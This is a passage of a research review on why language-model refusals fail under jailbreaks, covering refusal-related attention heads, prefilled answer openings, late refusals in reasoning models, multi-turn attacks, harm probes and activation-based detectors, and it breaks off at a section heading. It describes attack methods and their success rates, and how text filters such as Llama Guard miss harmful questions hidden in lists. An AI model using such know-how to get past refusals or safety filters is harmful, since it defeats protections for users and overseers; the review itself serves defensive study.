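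The concentration also seems to depend on training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on refusals while randomly switching off about half of the heads at each step. Afterwards, disabling the top heads did much less damage, and the rate of harmful answers to prompts with tuned suffixes fell from 74 percent to zero in Llama-3. They compared these models only with the originals, not with models given the same training with every head switched on, so the training itself may account for some of the gain.

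### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the failure as a competition between continuing and refusing in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*. They studied one kind of attack on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, in which the model sees what looks like the start of its own answer and tends to continue it. They selected ten influential heads by patching and disabled them one at a time. They called a head a safety head if disabling it made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if disabling it made them less common.

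For Llama-2, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 16 percent before any change. The table shows the rate after changing three heads of each kind:

| Heads | Disabled | Strengthened fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34% | 4% |
| Continuation | 11% | 64% |
| Random | 16% | – |

The effects are opposite partly because Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by what happened when they disabled them. The comparison with random heads shows that the effects depend on which three heads are chosen. Still, disabling the continuation heads only lowered the rate of harmful answers from 16 to 11 percent, so most of those answers didn't depend on these three heads. The much larger effects come from making the heads five times as strong as normal.

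Deng and colleagues then used a version of Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, which asks the model whether a request is harmful. Disabling the safety heads in Llama-2 lowered the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89 to 52 percent. In Qwen, disabling them changed nothing, but strengthening them fivefold lowered the share from 97 to 45 percent. Safety heads may therefore serve different functions in different models. The Llama heads seem to help the model recognise harm, while the Qwen heads seem to promote refusal, or perhaps just negative replies.

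### Can both signals be active at once?

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) measured how much each head directly favours a refusing word, such as "Sorry", over an affirming one, such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7B, a head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing and a head in layer 26 contributed most to affirming. The important heads were in the same places in Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned by other developers.

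The researchers then tested seven kinds of attack. The table shows four of them in Llama-2-7B. Each head has its own scale, where 1 is the refusing head's average for plain harmful prompts or the affirming head's average for harmless ones.

| Prompts | Refusing head | Affirming head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Tuned suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewritten by another model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
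| Nested fictional scenes | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Automatically varied templates | 0.28 | 0.07 |

In He and colleagues' experiments, tuned suffixes and rewritten prompts left the refusing head at full strength but also activated the affirming head. This fits their conclusion that every attack strengthens the affirming components, but contradicts their claim that every attack also suppresses the refusing ones. These attacks seem to override a refusal, whereas the nested scenes left the refusing head almost inactive, as one would expect if no refusal had formed.

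He and colleagues did not change either head to see what happened to the answer, so their measurements can't establish that the heads affect it. Across five models, a probe tended to score attacks as safer when they shifted these components more, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. The shifts and the scores could also be correlated without either one causing the other.

### Why the studies point to different layers

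Chowdhury and colleagues looked for influential heads only in Llama-3.1-8B. The four studies in the table below all tested Llama-2-7B, so differences between models can't explain why those four point to different layers.

| Study | Main layers in Llama-2-7B | What the method measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 0–3 (suppressed), 5–12 (persistent) | Estimated contribution to the refusal direction at layer 14 |
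| Huang and colleagues | Middle to upper, including 12 and 16 | Output along the refusal direction |
| Deng and colleagues | 15–17 and 25–27 | Effect on the predicted next word |
| He and colleagues | 21 and 26 | Direct effect on refusing and affirming words |

A study's method largely determines where it can find important heads. Yin et al. did not search beyond layer 14. He et al. counted only direct effects on the output, so a head that works through later layers would score close to zero. No individual head singled out in the text of one paper appears in another.

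Early heads could influence middle heads, which in turn influence the heads that favour particular words, but nobody has shown this. One could test this by weakening the early heads on a plain harmful request and checking whether the refusing head in layer 21 also becomes less active.

Even if the chain exists, the earliest heads are unlikely to carry a finished representation of harm. A head in layer 0 reads tokens before the model has combined them with their context, so it can respond to individual words but not to the meaning of the whole request. The two suppressed heads that Yin and colleagues show in detail are both in layer 0. The heads in layers 12 to 17 are better candidates. Huang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues found influential heads there in Llama-2, and Chowdhury and colleagues found them there in Llama-3.1. By that depth, the model has had enough layers to combine the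 words of the request, and enough remain for the result to affect the answer.

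## Refusal after the answer has begun

Each word a language model generates depends on the words it has already generated, so it can begin to refuse partway through an answer, or begin to refuse and then comply. Most of the readings so far come from the end of the prompt, on the assumption that refusal is determined before the first word of the answer.

### When someone else writes the opening

Anyone who runs an open model can write the first words of its answer and let the model continue. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon began the answers of four small chat models with an agreement to help with a harmful request. The last column of the table shows the average harm score, from 0 to 1, that a linear probe gave to the requests the models then answered.

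| Model | Refused, no opening | Refused, supplied opening | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

Two larger models held out a little better. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24 percent of the requests and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium 15 percent.

The probe reads the last token of the prompt, which comes before the supplied opening, so the harm scores are exactly the same with and without that opening, as Kwon points out. The high scores therefore cannot show that the harm signal survived the attack, but they do show that the models represented these requests as harmful before answering them. Kwon also compares them with the scores of refused requests, but so few refusals were left that the "refused" group is the same requests without the opening.

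The strength of the harm signal seems to matter when refusals and answers are more evenly split. With a weaker opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, and the harm score predicted which ones it refused with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer.

### Why the opening works

To find where the opening takes effect, Kwon added the harm direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations over different parts of a window covering the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens. Adding it throughout the window brought refusals back to 41 percent. Adding it to only the first half, which is the opening plus about seven tokens, brought them back to 42 percent, while adding it to only the second half gave 6 percent even at double strength. Random directions of the same length also restored some refusals, averaging 14 percent in a similar test where the harm direction restored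 48 percent, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model.

In a more informative experiment, Kwon stopped the first few newly written tokens from attending to the supplied opening. Refusals rose from 3 to 24 percent, and the share of answers with harmful instructions fell from 51 to 18 percent. Cutting the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect. In the base version of the model, cutting attention to the opening reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 percent.

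The base model has no trained refusal to suppress, yet it depends on the opening in much the same way. So the opening seems to work mainly because language models continue the text they are given. That still counts as overriding a refusal, but it doesn't require specifically targeting the refusal signal. This explanation is incomplete, since most answers still contained no refusal after the cut.

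### Is the decision spread over many directions?

Kwon also used the 70 requests with the weaker opening to look for the decision to refuse in the model's activations. The best difference in means between refused and answered requests at any layer predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.73. A linear probe that could weight every coordinate freely reached about 0.85. Under the full-strength opening, steering with a difference in means restored no refusals at any steering strength. Kwon concludes that the decision is readable but multidimensional, so no single direction controls it.

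The comparison doesn't establish this, because a linear probe also uses a single direction. Its weights define that direction, and its output is the weighted sum of the coordinates. Suppose refused requests average $(1,0)$ and answered ones $(0,0)$, and that the topic of each request adds the same random amount to both coordinates. Projecting onto the difference in means, $(1,0)$, gives the first coordinate, including all of its topic noise. Projecting onto $(1,-1)$ cancels the noise and separates the two groups perfectly.

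The gap between 0.73 and 0.85 may therefore exist only because the difference in means is a poor way to find the best direction. The steering test used the difference in means, so it doesn't show whether the probe's better direction would have worked. The gap is also uncertain because there were so few requests (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.33), and SmolLM2 showed no gap.

### Refusals that turn into answers

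A model can also begin to refuse and then comply. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful coding examples, then measured this behavior. They grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the answer would open with a refusal.

| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Began as a refusal, then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
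| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

A measure based on the first token, like the log-odds score that Arditi and colleagues use, would count at least 100 of these 110 requests as likely refusals. Even in the group where refusal looked almost certain, more than two thirds of the requests led to harmful content.

This is an extreme case because fine-tuning had taught the model to produce harmful code. That training seems to have damaged the rest of the refusal more than the opening words. Tian and colleagues don't show how often an unmodified model does the same with a nested request. Still, their result is a reason to score whole answers, especially when an experiment has altered the model.

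### Harm signals in the model's own words

A model that misses the harm in a request might still detect it in the answer it is writing. *HARC* tests this with directions computed from the answer instead of the prompt. The researchers averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: refusals of harmful requests, harmful answers to the same requests, and answers to harmless requests. They obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction. With $R$, $H$ and $B$ for the three averages, the answer-side directions are

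$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto H - B, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} \propto R - H$$

each scaled to length one. The refusals and the harmful answers respond to the same requests, so the topic largely cancels out of the refusal direction. It doesn't cancel out of the harm direction, which can also pick up differences in subject matter.

In Llama-3.1-8B, answers obtained through persona framing or rewording had strong readings on both the harm and refusal directions. For rewording, the harm signal had been negative at the end of the prompt, so it reversed during the answer. Answers obtained through code had only a moderate harm signal, and their refusal reading was negative in late layers. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, except that its refusal reading for code stayed near zero. The researchers took each group's reading at the token where it peaked, which makes a signal easier to find.

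Once a model has started to give harmful instructions in ordinary language, it can represent the harm without having to recognize it in a disguised request, which makes the return of the harm signal less surprising. When the request is in code, the answer is often code too, which probably keeps some of the harm disguised.

*HARC* also interprets the refusal readings as a refusal signal that arrives too late to change the answer. Some of that signal may just be harm, because the two answer-side directions overlap. Their cosine similarity in Llama is 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27, and in Qwen it reaches 0.69 at layer 27. Suppose harmless answers average $(0,0)$, harmful answers $(3,0)$ and refusals $(4,2)$. The harm direction then points along $(3,0)$ and the refusal direction along $(1,2)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.45. On the refusal direction, harmful answers read

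$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 0 \times 2}{\sqrt{1^2+2^2}} \approx 1.3$$

compared with 0 for harmless answers, although they contain no refusal.

In the example, refusals also score higher on the harm direction than harmful answers do, 4 against 3. The same must be true in the real models, because it follows from how the two directions are defined whenever their cosine similarity is positive. The harm direction therefore can't be measuring how harmful the answer is. It may measure how much the exchange is about something harmful, which refusals often state outright.

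### A late refusal, traced

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces one late refusal step by step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in a word puzzle and asked how to make one. The model wrote the word, gave one sentence of general explanation, then stopped and refused.

The researchers used attribution graphs, which split activations into features with recognisable meanings and estimate how much each contributes to the next token. The graph for the first word of the answer showed separate groups of features promoting different parts of the word, but nothing combined them into the idea of a bomb. The model produced the word without representing its meaning, so it had not yet recognised anything harmful to refuse.

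Writing the word did not trigger a refusal either. Features for bombs and for a request for instructions were now active, but the model had not connected them. Features for making a bomb became active only when the model restated the request in its own words, and they then reached about 80 percent of the level they reach when the question is asked directly. When the researchers activated one of these features earlier, as the model wrote the word, it could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely outcome.

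Even after the model had made the connection, it had only about a 5 percent chance of starting to refuse at the next word. It finished the sentence first. At the full stop, features for harmful requests combined with features for starting a new sentence to promote the word "However", which opened the refusal. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that refusals tend to come after a sentence has ended. This is plausibly because breaking off mid-sentence is ungrammatical, and models rarely write ungrammatical text.

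The role of the new-sentence features is only partly clear. When the researchers switched them off but held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly still refused, but without the word "However". When they also let the attention patterns change, the model kept complying. Attention therefore plays an important part in the refusal, but these graphs don't trace it.

In this answer the model first failed to detect the harm, then detected it but kept answering. A single label for the whole answer would not show that change. The case comes from one prompt in one model, and Anthropic says it chose examples where the method gave useful results.

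### Models that reason first

A model that reasons before answering can decide to refuse at many more points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests whether the reasoning affects the outcome. The researchers gave 1,946 harmful and borderline requests to four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each model wrote five passages of reasoning per request and five answers per passage, and a separate model scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

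The reasoning before an answer influences whether the model refuses. In all four models, scores varied less among answers that followed the same reasoning passage than across passages. To illustrate, if all five answers after one passage scored 0 and all five after another scored 1, the standard deviation would be zero within each passage but 0.5 across both. If the prompt alone determined whether the model refuses, the choice of passage would make no difference to the scores.

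A passage that ends by announcing a refusal will naturally lead to one, so the researchers also looked for the point where the outcome became fixed. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In a Qwen model that had imitated the same larger model, those sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

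The researchers suggest that imitation may produce reasoning that looks like deliberation but doesn't work like it. That is possible, but gpt-oss-20b is also larger and has had explicit safety training. The test covered only 32 requests per model, all chosen because their outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, so it provides little evidence about requests that a model nearly always refuses.

### A sudden drop before the answer

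Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe on activations to tell refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to harmless ones, then applied it at every token of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the estimated probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the few template tokens that close the reasoning. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no fall.

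They describe this as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. But the two groups of training examples differ in harm as well as refusal, so a high reading in the middle of the reasoning could mean only that the model is reasoning about something harmful.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured harm recognition and refusal separately, and its results support that second reading. Harm stayed readable at every point sampled in the reasoning, although less clearly in the middle. The MLPs contributed only weakly to refusal a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but their contribution jumped at the start of the answer. If the same holds in the models that Yin, Leong and colleagues studied, the drop would mean that refusal failed to form when it was due, rather than that an existing refusal collapsed.

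This is consistent with the finding that a first sentence can determine whether the model refuses. An early sentence can make a refusal predictable by steering the reasoning that follows, even if the model computes the refusal only when the answer starts.

Yin, Leong and colleagues also looked for attention heads that lowered the probe's reading at the drop. Disabling about 3 percent of the heads brought attack success rates below 10 percent. Those tests used only harmful requests, so the models may have become more likely to refuse any request. Cutting the reasoning short also shrank the drop and increased refusals, which fits the finding by Zhao, Fu and colleagues that refusal signals weaken as harmless reasoning gets longer.

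### Harm spread over several turns

In a conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt, so harm can build up over several messages that each look fairly innocent alone. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used three automated methods to generate such conversations for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They computed harm directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics, then tested the directions on different goals.

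Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate in later turns, most clearly in the middle and late layers. The researchers suggest that later messages may be more explicit. That can't be the whole explanation, because separation generally got worse when the model read only the current message. It also got worse when they merged the conversation into one message, so the division into turns seems to matter. However, the harmful conversations came from programs trying to get round refusal, so the directions may partly reflect how such programs write.

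Husieva and Alvarez approximated the refusal direction with the difference in mean activations between successful and failed attacks at the marker that closes the user's turn. This direction had a low cosine similarity with the harm directions and separated harmful from harmless conversations less well than they did. Husieva and Alvarez infer that these attacks do not succeed by hiding the harm. The growing separation supports this better than the low similarity does, since directions from different tokens can differ for other reasons. They didn't steer or patch anything, so we don't know whether the model could have used the harm signal to refuse.

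Their result seems to conflict with earlier work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five hand-written conversations with Llama-3-8B and found that, as the turns accumulated, the model's activations on its own final answer moved towards those for harmless exchanges. They measured the answer rather than the user's message, and compared it with single-turn examples. A conversation can look harmless along a direction computed from single prompts and still be distinguishable from harmless ones along a direction computed from conversations. In Husieva and Alvarez's tests, the single-prompt direction was also less consistent, particularly in early layers.

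## Does the model know that the request is harmful?

It is tempting to conclude that a model often knows a nested request is harmful and answers it anyway. Zhao and colleagues write that some attacks weaken refusal signals "without reversing the model's internal belief of harmfulness". The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Probes can separate harmful requests from harmless ones.
2. The probes detect harm and not just wording.
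3. The signal is still there when the request is nested.
4. The model could use the signal to refuse.

Few dispute that probes can separate harmful from harmless requests when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 open chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On familiar kinds of prompt, every classifier that read the models' activations had an AUROC of at least 0.998. But a classifier that saw only which words and word pairs a prompt contained reached 0.96 to 0.98.

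### Do probes detect harm or wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues argue in *False Sense of Security* (2025) that probes mostly learn superficial patterns. They trained probes on plain prompts in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but 0 to 43 percent accurate on harmful prompts from two other public test sets.

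GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63 to 92 percent of the rewritten prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes labelled 83 to 100 percent of the prompts correctly.

These probes had clearly learned the style of their training data. One, in Llama-3.1-70B, flagged 5.4 percent of the harmless instructions in one new dataset but only 0.4 percent of the harmful ones in another. A badly placed threshold alone can't explain this, because a probe that generally scored harmful prompts higher would flag more of them at any threshold. The harmful examples in its training data came from a collection of questions, so it may have learned to tell questions from instructions.

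The activations may still contain information about harm, since a probe that can succeed on style alone doesn't have to learn anything else. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether plain prompts were safe, and the models were right 96.5 to 100 percent of the time, including on the test sets where the probes had failed. Some of the rewritten prompts were also flawed tests. The instructions to GPT-4o called for similar-looking or similar-sounding words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the results may have looked like misspelt harmful requests.

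Mishra and colleagues used a harder test, with existing requests reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. A linear probe at the last token of the user's instruction had a typical AUROC of 0.81. A classifier trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples (vectors in which a separate, general-purpose model summarises a text) reached 0.79, and the word-based classifier reached 0.75. The chat models' activations therefore added little to what other software could extract from the text, which is a reason not to treat a good probe score as a discovery about the model. The probe may still read more than surface wording, because sentence embeddings also capture meaning, and in a plain prompt any information about harm has to come from the text.

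### When one word changes the response

Wording affects refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) inserted an unrelated harmful word into 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused 39 percent of the time on average. In a separate chat, they asked the same model to name the word that didn't belong. Among prompts where it named the word with a probability above 0.9, the refusal rate rose by 31 percentage points with the word at the start, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end. Across eight models with up to 27 billion parameters, inserting a word at the end raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points.

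The model named the irrelevant word in one chat and refused in another, so it may not have recognised the word as irrelevant when it refused. In a related test on harmless prompts, 98.6 percent of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. If the model read the prompt that way, refusing was a sensible response to a misread request. The model's ability to name the word also made little difference, since the increases were almost the same (0.32, 0.18 and 0.30) when the researchers included the prompts where it couldn't do so reliably.

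The activations suggest that the inserted word affects refusal late in the computation. At the position of that word, the change in activations was mostly specific to the word and hardly predicted refusal. At the answer-start position, different harmful words shifted the activations in a similar direction, and the size of the shift predicted refusal much better. Subtracting 1.5 times the average shift removed between 41 and 92 percent of the increase in refusals, depending on the model. Subtracting random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

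This is good evidence that single words influence refusal, but the study did not test harm probes at the request position. A model's refusals could be more sensitive to wording than its representation of harm is.

### Matched pairs and alarming but harmless prompts

If probes detect only topics or alarming words, they should fail to rank a harmful request above a harmless one on the same topic and should flag harmless requests that sound dangerous.

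Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested the first prediction in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including two that other developers had modified to refuse less. Schwarz trained the probes on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then applied them to 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one was harmful and the other legitimate, such as deploying malicious software and analysing it. The harmful request scored higher in 83 to 93 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. If a probe detected only the topic, the harmful request would score higher in about 50 percent.

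Yet the AUROC over all the requests fell from above 0.99 on ordinary prompts to between 0.70 and 0.86. Two invented pairs show how both results can hold:

| Topic | Score of harmful request | Score of harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 9 | 7 |
| Forgery | 6 | 4 |

The harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in each pair, but the harmless request about software scores higher than the harmful one about forgery. One of the four comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request is therefore wrong, and the AUROC is 0.75. The real probes seem to mix the danger of the topic with the harm of the requested action. Schwarz trained new probes directly on matched pairs in three of the models, and these probes did separate the two, so the activations contained more information than the original probes used. The test doesn't completely rule out that the probes respond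 to wording, because the two requests in a pair have to differ in some words.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon tested the effect of alarming words on Qwen2.5-1.5B by comparing harmful prompts with and without such words, all from a single dataset. The model refused all of them, and the probe's average score was 0.98 for both groups, so close to the maximum that a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Harmless prompts that sounded dangerous averaged only 0.23, although the model refused 59 percent of them. This fits the idea that refusal reacts to wording more than the harm signal does.

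Kwon's probe wrongly flagged 12 percent of these harmless prompts, while Wang and colleagues found error rates of 40 to 80 percent on the same public set. The difference may come largely from the training data. When Kwon trained the probe on harmful prompts from several sources, its error rate rose to 64 percent.

Probes can therefore detect something about harm beyond topic and trigger words, but how much they detect depends on the examples used to train them.

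### Does the signal survive nesting?

The most direct evidence against this premise is in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026). They applied 26 kinds of attack to 352 harmful requests in seven older chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They computed a harm direction at the last token of the instruction by subtracting the average activation for harmless rewrites of the requests from the average for the originals. They then measured its cosine similarity to the activations during successful attacks.

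At the end of the instruction, the similarity was lower for requests with an attack than for the same requests without one. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. But a larger drop didn't mean a more successful attack. One of the two kinds of attack with the largest drops succeeded only 33 percent of the time in Vicuna 13B, while another kind succeeded about 96 percent of the time in Qwen1.5 14B with a smaller drop.

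A lower cosine similarity also doesn't have to mean a weaker harm signal, because it depends on everything else in the activation. Suppose a plain request produces $(3,0)$ and the harm direction is $(1,0)$. If an attack adds 4 in the second coordinate, the similarity becomes

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}} = 0.6$$

It has fallen from 1 to 0.6, but the harm component is still 3. Ball and colleagues also didn't put harmless requests into the same attacks, so their measurements can't distinguish whether the attacks remove the contrast between harmful and harmless requests or shift both. If an attack adds text after the request, the last token of the instruction no longer belongs to the request.

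Their steering experiment tests whether the change affects attack success. For each kind of attack, they computed the average shift it caused in the activations, then subtracted that shift while the model processed other attacks that had succeeded. They repeated this after removing the harm direction from the shift. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded in four of the models.

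| Model | Full shift subtracted | Shift without harm direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0 | 30 | 61 |
| MPT 7B | 5 | 7 | 71 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 58 | 80 |

In every model except MPT, much of the effect of subtracting the attacks' shift in activations depended on the harm direction. Ball and colleagues infer that lowering the model's perception of harm is a central mechanism of these attacks, though not the only one. But the attacks had shifted activations away from harm, so subtracting the shift added the harm direction, which they confirm makes models refuse even harmless questions. Removing that direction from the shift would therefore weaken the intervention even if the attacks had succeeded for some other reason.

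They offer two other explanations. A model may recognise the harm without this leading it to refuse, or the instructions may override a refusal even when the model perceives the harm as high.

Mishra and colleagues found better-controlled evidence for doubt when they tested Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, on harmful and harmless requests in the same kinds of adversarial wrapper. The share of harmful requests it missed plus the share of harmless ones it flagged came to between 0.78 and 0.96, where guessing gives 1. Because the harmless requests were wrapped too, a shift common to all wrapped prompts can't explain this failure.

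Their results also show why testing a single direction can't establish that the harm signal is gone. Surrounding harmful requests with a persuasive argument lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class didn't show this drop, and on these requests it beat the comparable classifier based on sentence embeddings in all 15 models. The activations evidently still contained information about harm that Latent Guard missed.

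Whether the model recognizes a nested request as harmful depends on the wrapper. According to Kim and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues, the harmful question in a list and the request in a role-play remained readable as harmful at their own tokens. In *HARC*'s measurements, code suppressed both the harm and the refusal directions but persona framing did not, although the paper's abstract describes attacks in general as suppressing both.

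### Could the model use the signal?

An outside classifier can use information in ways that the model can't. For example, Llorente-Saguer's detector takes the maximum of each coordinate over a request's tokens, which the model doesn't do. Llorente-Saguer therefore warns that probing finds a direction that works for one way of extracting activations, rather than a unique feature of the model's computation.

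Mishra and colleagues tested whether a harm reading reflects a judgement about the request or the model's own plan to refuse. They compared pairs of models on the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_A$ be the AUROC with which model $A$'s reading predicts $A$'s refusals on those prompts, and $\pi_B$ the same for model $B$. Then

$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1$$

If the two models have identical readings, $\Pi$ is zero: a reading that predicts $A$'s refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 predicts $B$'s with 0.3, because $B$ refused exactly the prompts that $A$ answered. The typical value of $\Pi$ for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the last token of the instruction and 0.23 at the last token before the answer, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal.

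The reading at the end of the instruction is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular model will refuse. This supports treating the reading as a judgement about the request, but it doesn't mean that models ignore the reading when they refuse. If two models have the same harm reading for every prompt, but one refuses above 3 and the other above 5, only the first will refuse prompts with readings between 3 and 5. $\Pi$ is then zero, even though both models base their refusals on the reading.

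Researchers have to change a model's activations to test whether the harmfulness signal affects its output. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test shows that moving activations along the harmfulness direction can change a model's answer about harm. But adding the direction supplies the signal from outside, so even if this makes the model refuse a nested request again, the signal may have been absent before the intervention.

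Testing the same edit on harmless requests helps with this problem. Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 5, and a wrapper leaves harmful requests at 3 and harmless ones at 1. Adding 3 to both gives 6 and 4, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. If the wrapper had erased the difference, the edit would affect both kinds equally. Chowdhury and colleagues got a result similar to the first case in their role-play experiments, where an edit at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B made harmful answers less common but barely changed refusals of harmless requests. Some difference between the requests must therefore still have influenced the response inside the wrapper. That difference could partly be in wording, however, and the edits were not selective in Gemma 2 9B.

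Kwon's experiments with a supplied opening show why such controls matter. Replacing the activation at the start of Qwen2.5-1.5B's response with an average from harmful prompts restored refusal in every case, but so did using an average from harmless prompts, because the replacement itself disrupted the answer.

In a more specific test, Kwon measured how activations early in the response differed between runs without the opening, which the model refused, and runs with it. Adding this difference back raised refusals from about 0 to 74 percent on new harmful requests, but only from 12 to 18 percent on harmless ones. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The edit's effect clearly depended on the request, but the difference includes everything that separates refusing from complying, not just information about harm.

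When Kwon added the harm direction at every token, including those in the prompt, instead of only during the response, refusals of harmful requests rose by 10 percentage points, but refusals of harmless ones rose by 28. Kwon therefore calls the harm direction a good "read-out" but a poor "write-handle", meaning that it is good for detecting harm but can't reliably control refusal.

### Three senses of "know"

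The claim that a model knows a request is harmful can mean that this information is decodable (a classifier can recover it from the activations), causally active (changing it changes the response) or reportable (the model outputs it when asked).

A model can know something in one of these senses but not in another. Llorente-Saguer's detector shows only that harm is decodable. The word-insertion study shows that a model can report in one chat that a word is out of place, yet treat it as part of the request in another chat. Asking a model whether a request is harmful also creates a new prompt, which may lead the model to compute something it wouldn't compute when simply answering.

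The evidence for nested requests reaches different senses for different wrappers:

| Form of nesting | Decodable at the request | Causally active | Reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Yes | Indirect evidence | One example in written reasoning |
| Role-play | Yes | Yes in some tests | Often, in written reasoning |
| Code | Weakly, if at all | Unclear | For offensive words, when told to check |
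| Look-alike characters | Uncertain | In some models | Not tested |
| Fixed answer format | Not measured | Unclear | Not tested |
| Harmless task on harmful text | Uncertain | After a written safety check | Yes, but tested only on harmful passages |

Role-play comes closest to satisfying all three senses of "know", but the probes, the edits and the written reasoning come from different models and prompts. For lists, the evidence of causal activity is that adding more harmful questions made harmful answers less common. The model must have been responding to something about those questions, but it may not have used the signal the probe found.

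When probes are inconclusive, a model's behaviour can also show that some information affects its response. With look-alike characters, Qwen2.5-7B still refused far more harmful requests than harmless ones in the same template, so some difference between the two kinds of request affected its response. Llama-3.1-8B refused both equally often, so it may have failed to detect the harm or stopped using that information.

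The evidence that the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse is much weaker for harmful requests written as code. The harmfulness direction gave almost no reading in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4-mini could spot offensive words when told to look for them, but this doesn't show that a model can recognise a harmful purpose expressed as a program. Asking models whether such programs serve a harmful purpose, with harmless programs of the same form for comparison, would test whether they can.

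## Detectors that read a model's internal activations

If a model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones when it fails to refuse, a second program can use that difference to block the harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, reads the activation at the last token of the request and checks whether it is closer to those for harmful requests or harmless ones. In their tests on attack prompts that use persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75 percent of the time using Qwen2's activations, while Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, was right 17.8 percent of the time. A detector must also let harmless requests through, and Latent Guard did little better than guessing when Mishra and colleagues tested it on both harmful and harmless requests wrapped in other content.

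### Text filters on lists

Moderation models such as Llama Guard read the text and don't need access to activations. Kim and colleagues tested three of them on harmful questions, first alone and then in lists with harmless questions. The table gives the percentage each one flagged.

| Questions in the prompt | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI Moderation | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 69 | 37 |
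| 3 | 63 | 57 | 22 |
| 5 | 46 | 50 | 19 |
| 7 | 34 | 49 | 18 |
| 9 | 27 | 43 | 19 |

Llama Guard 4 was the best of the three on single questions but fell behind OpenAI's filter once the list had five questions. Llama Guard 4 is itself a language model, so a list may dilute its harm signal too. It also has to assign one label to a text that is mostly harmless maths.

A service could split a list and check each question separately, which should bring the detection rate back to about that for single questions. Stories and programs are harder to split.

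### Averaging hides a short harmful passage

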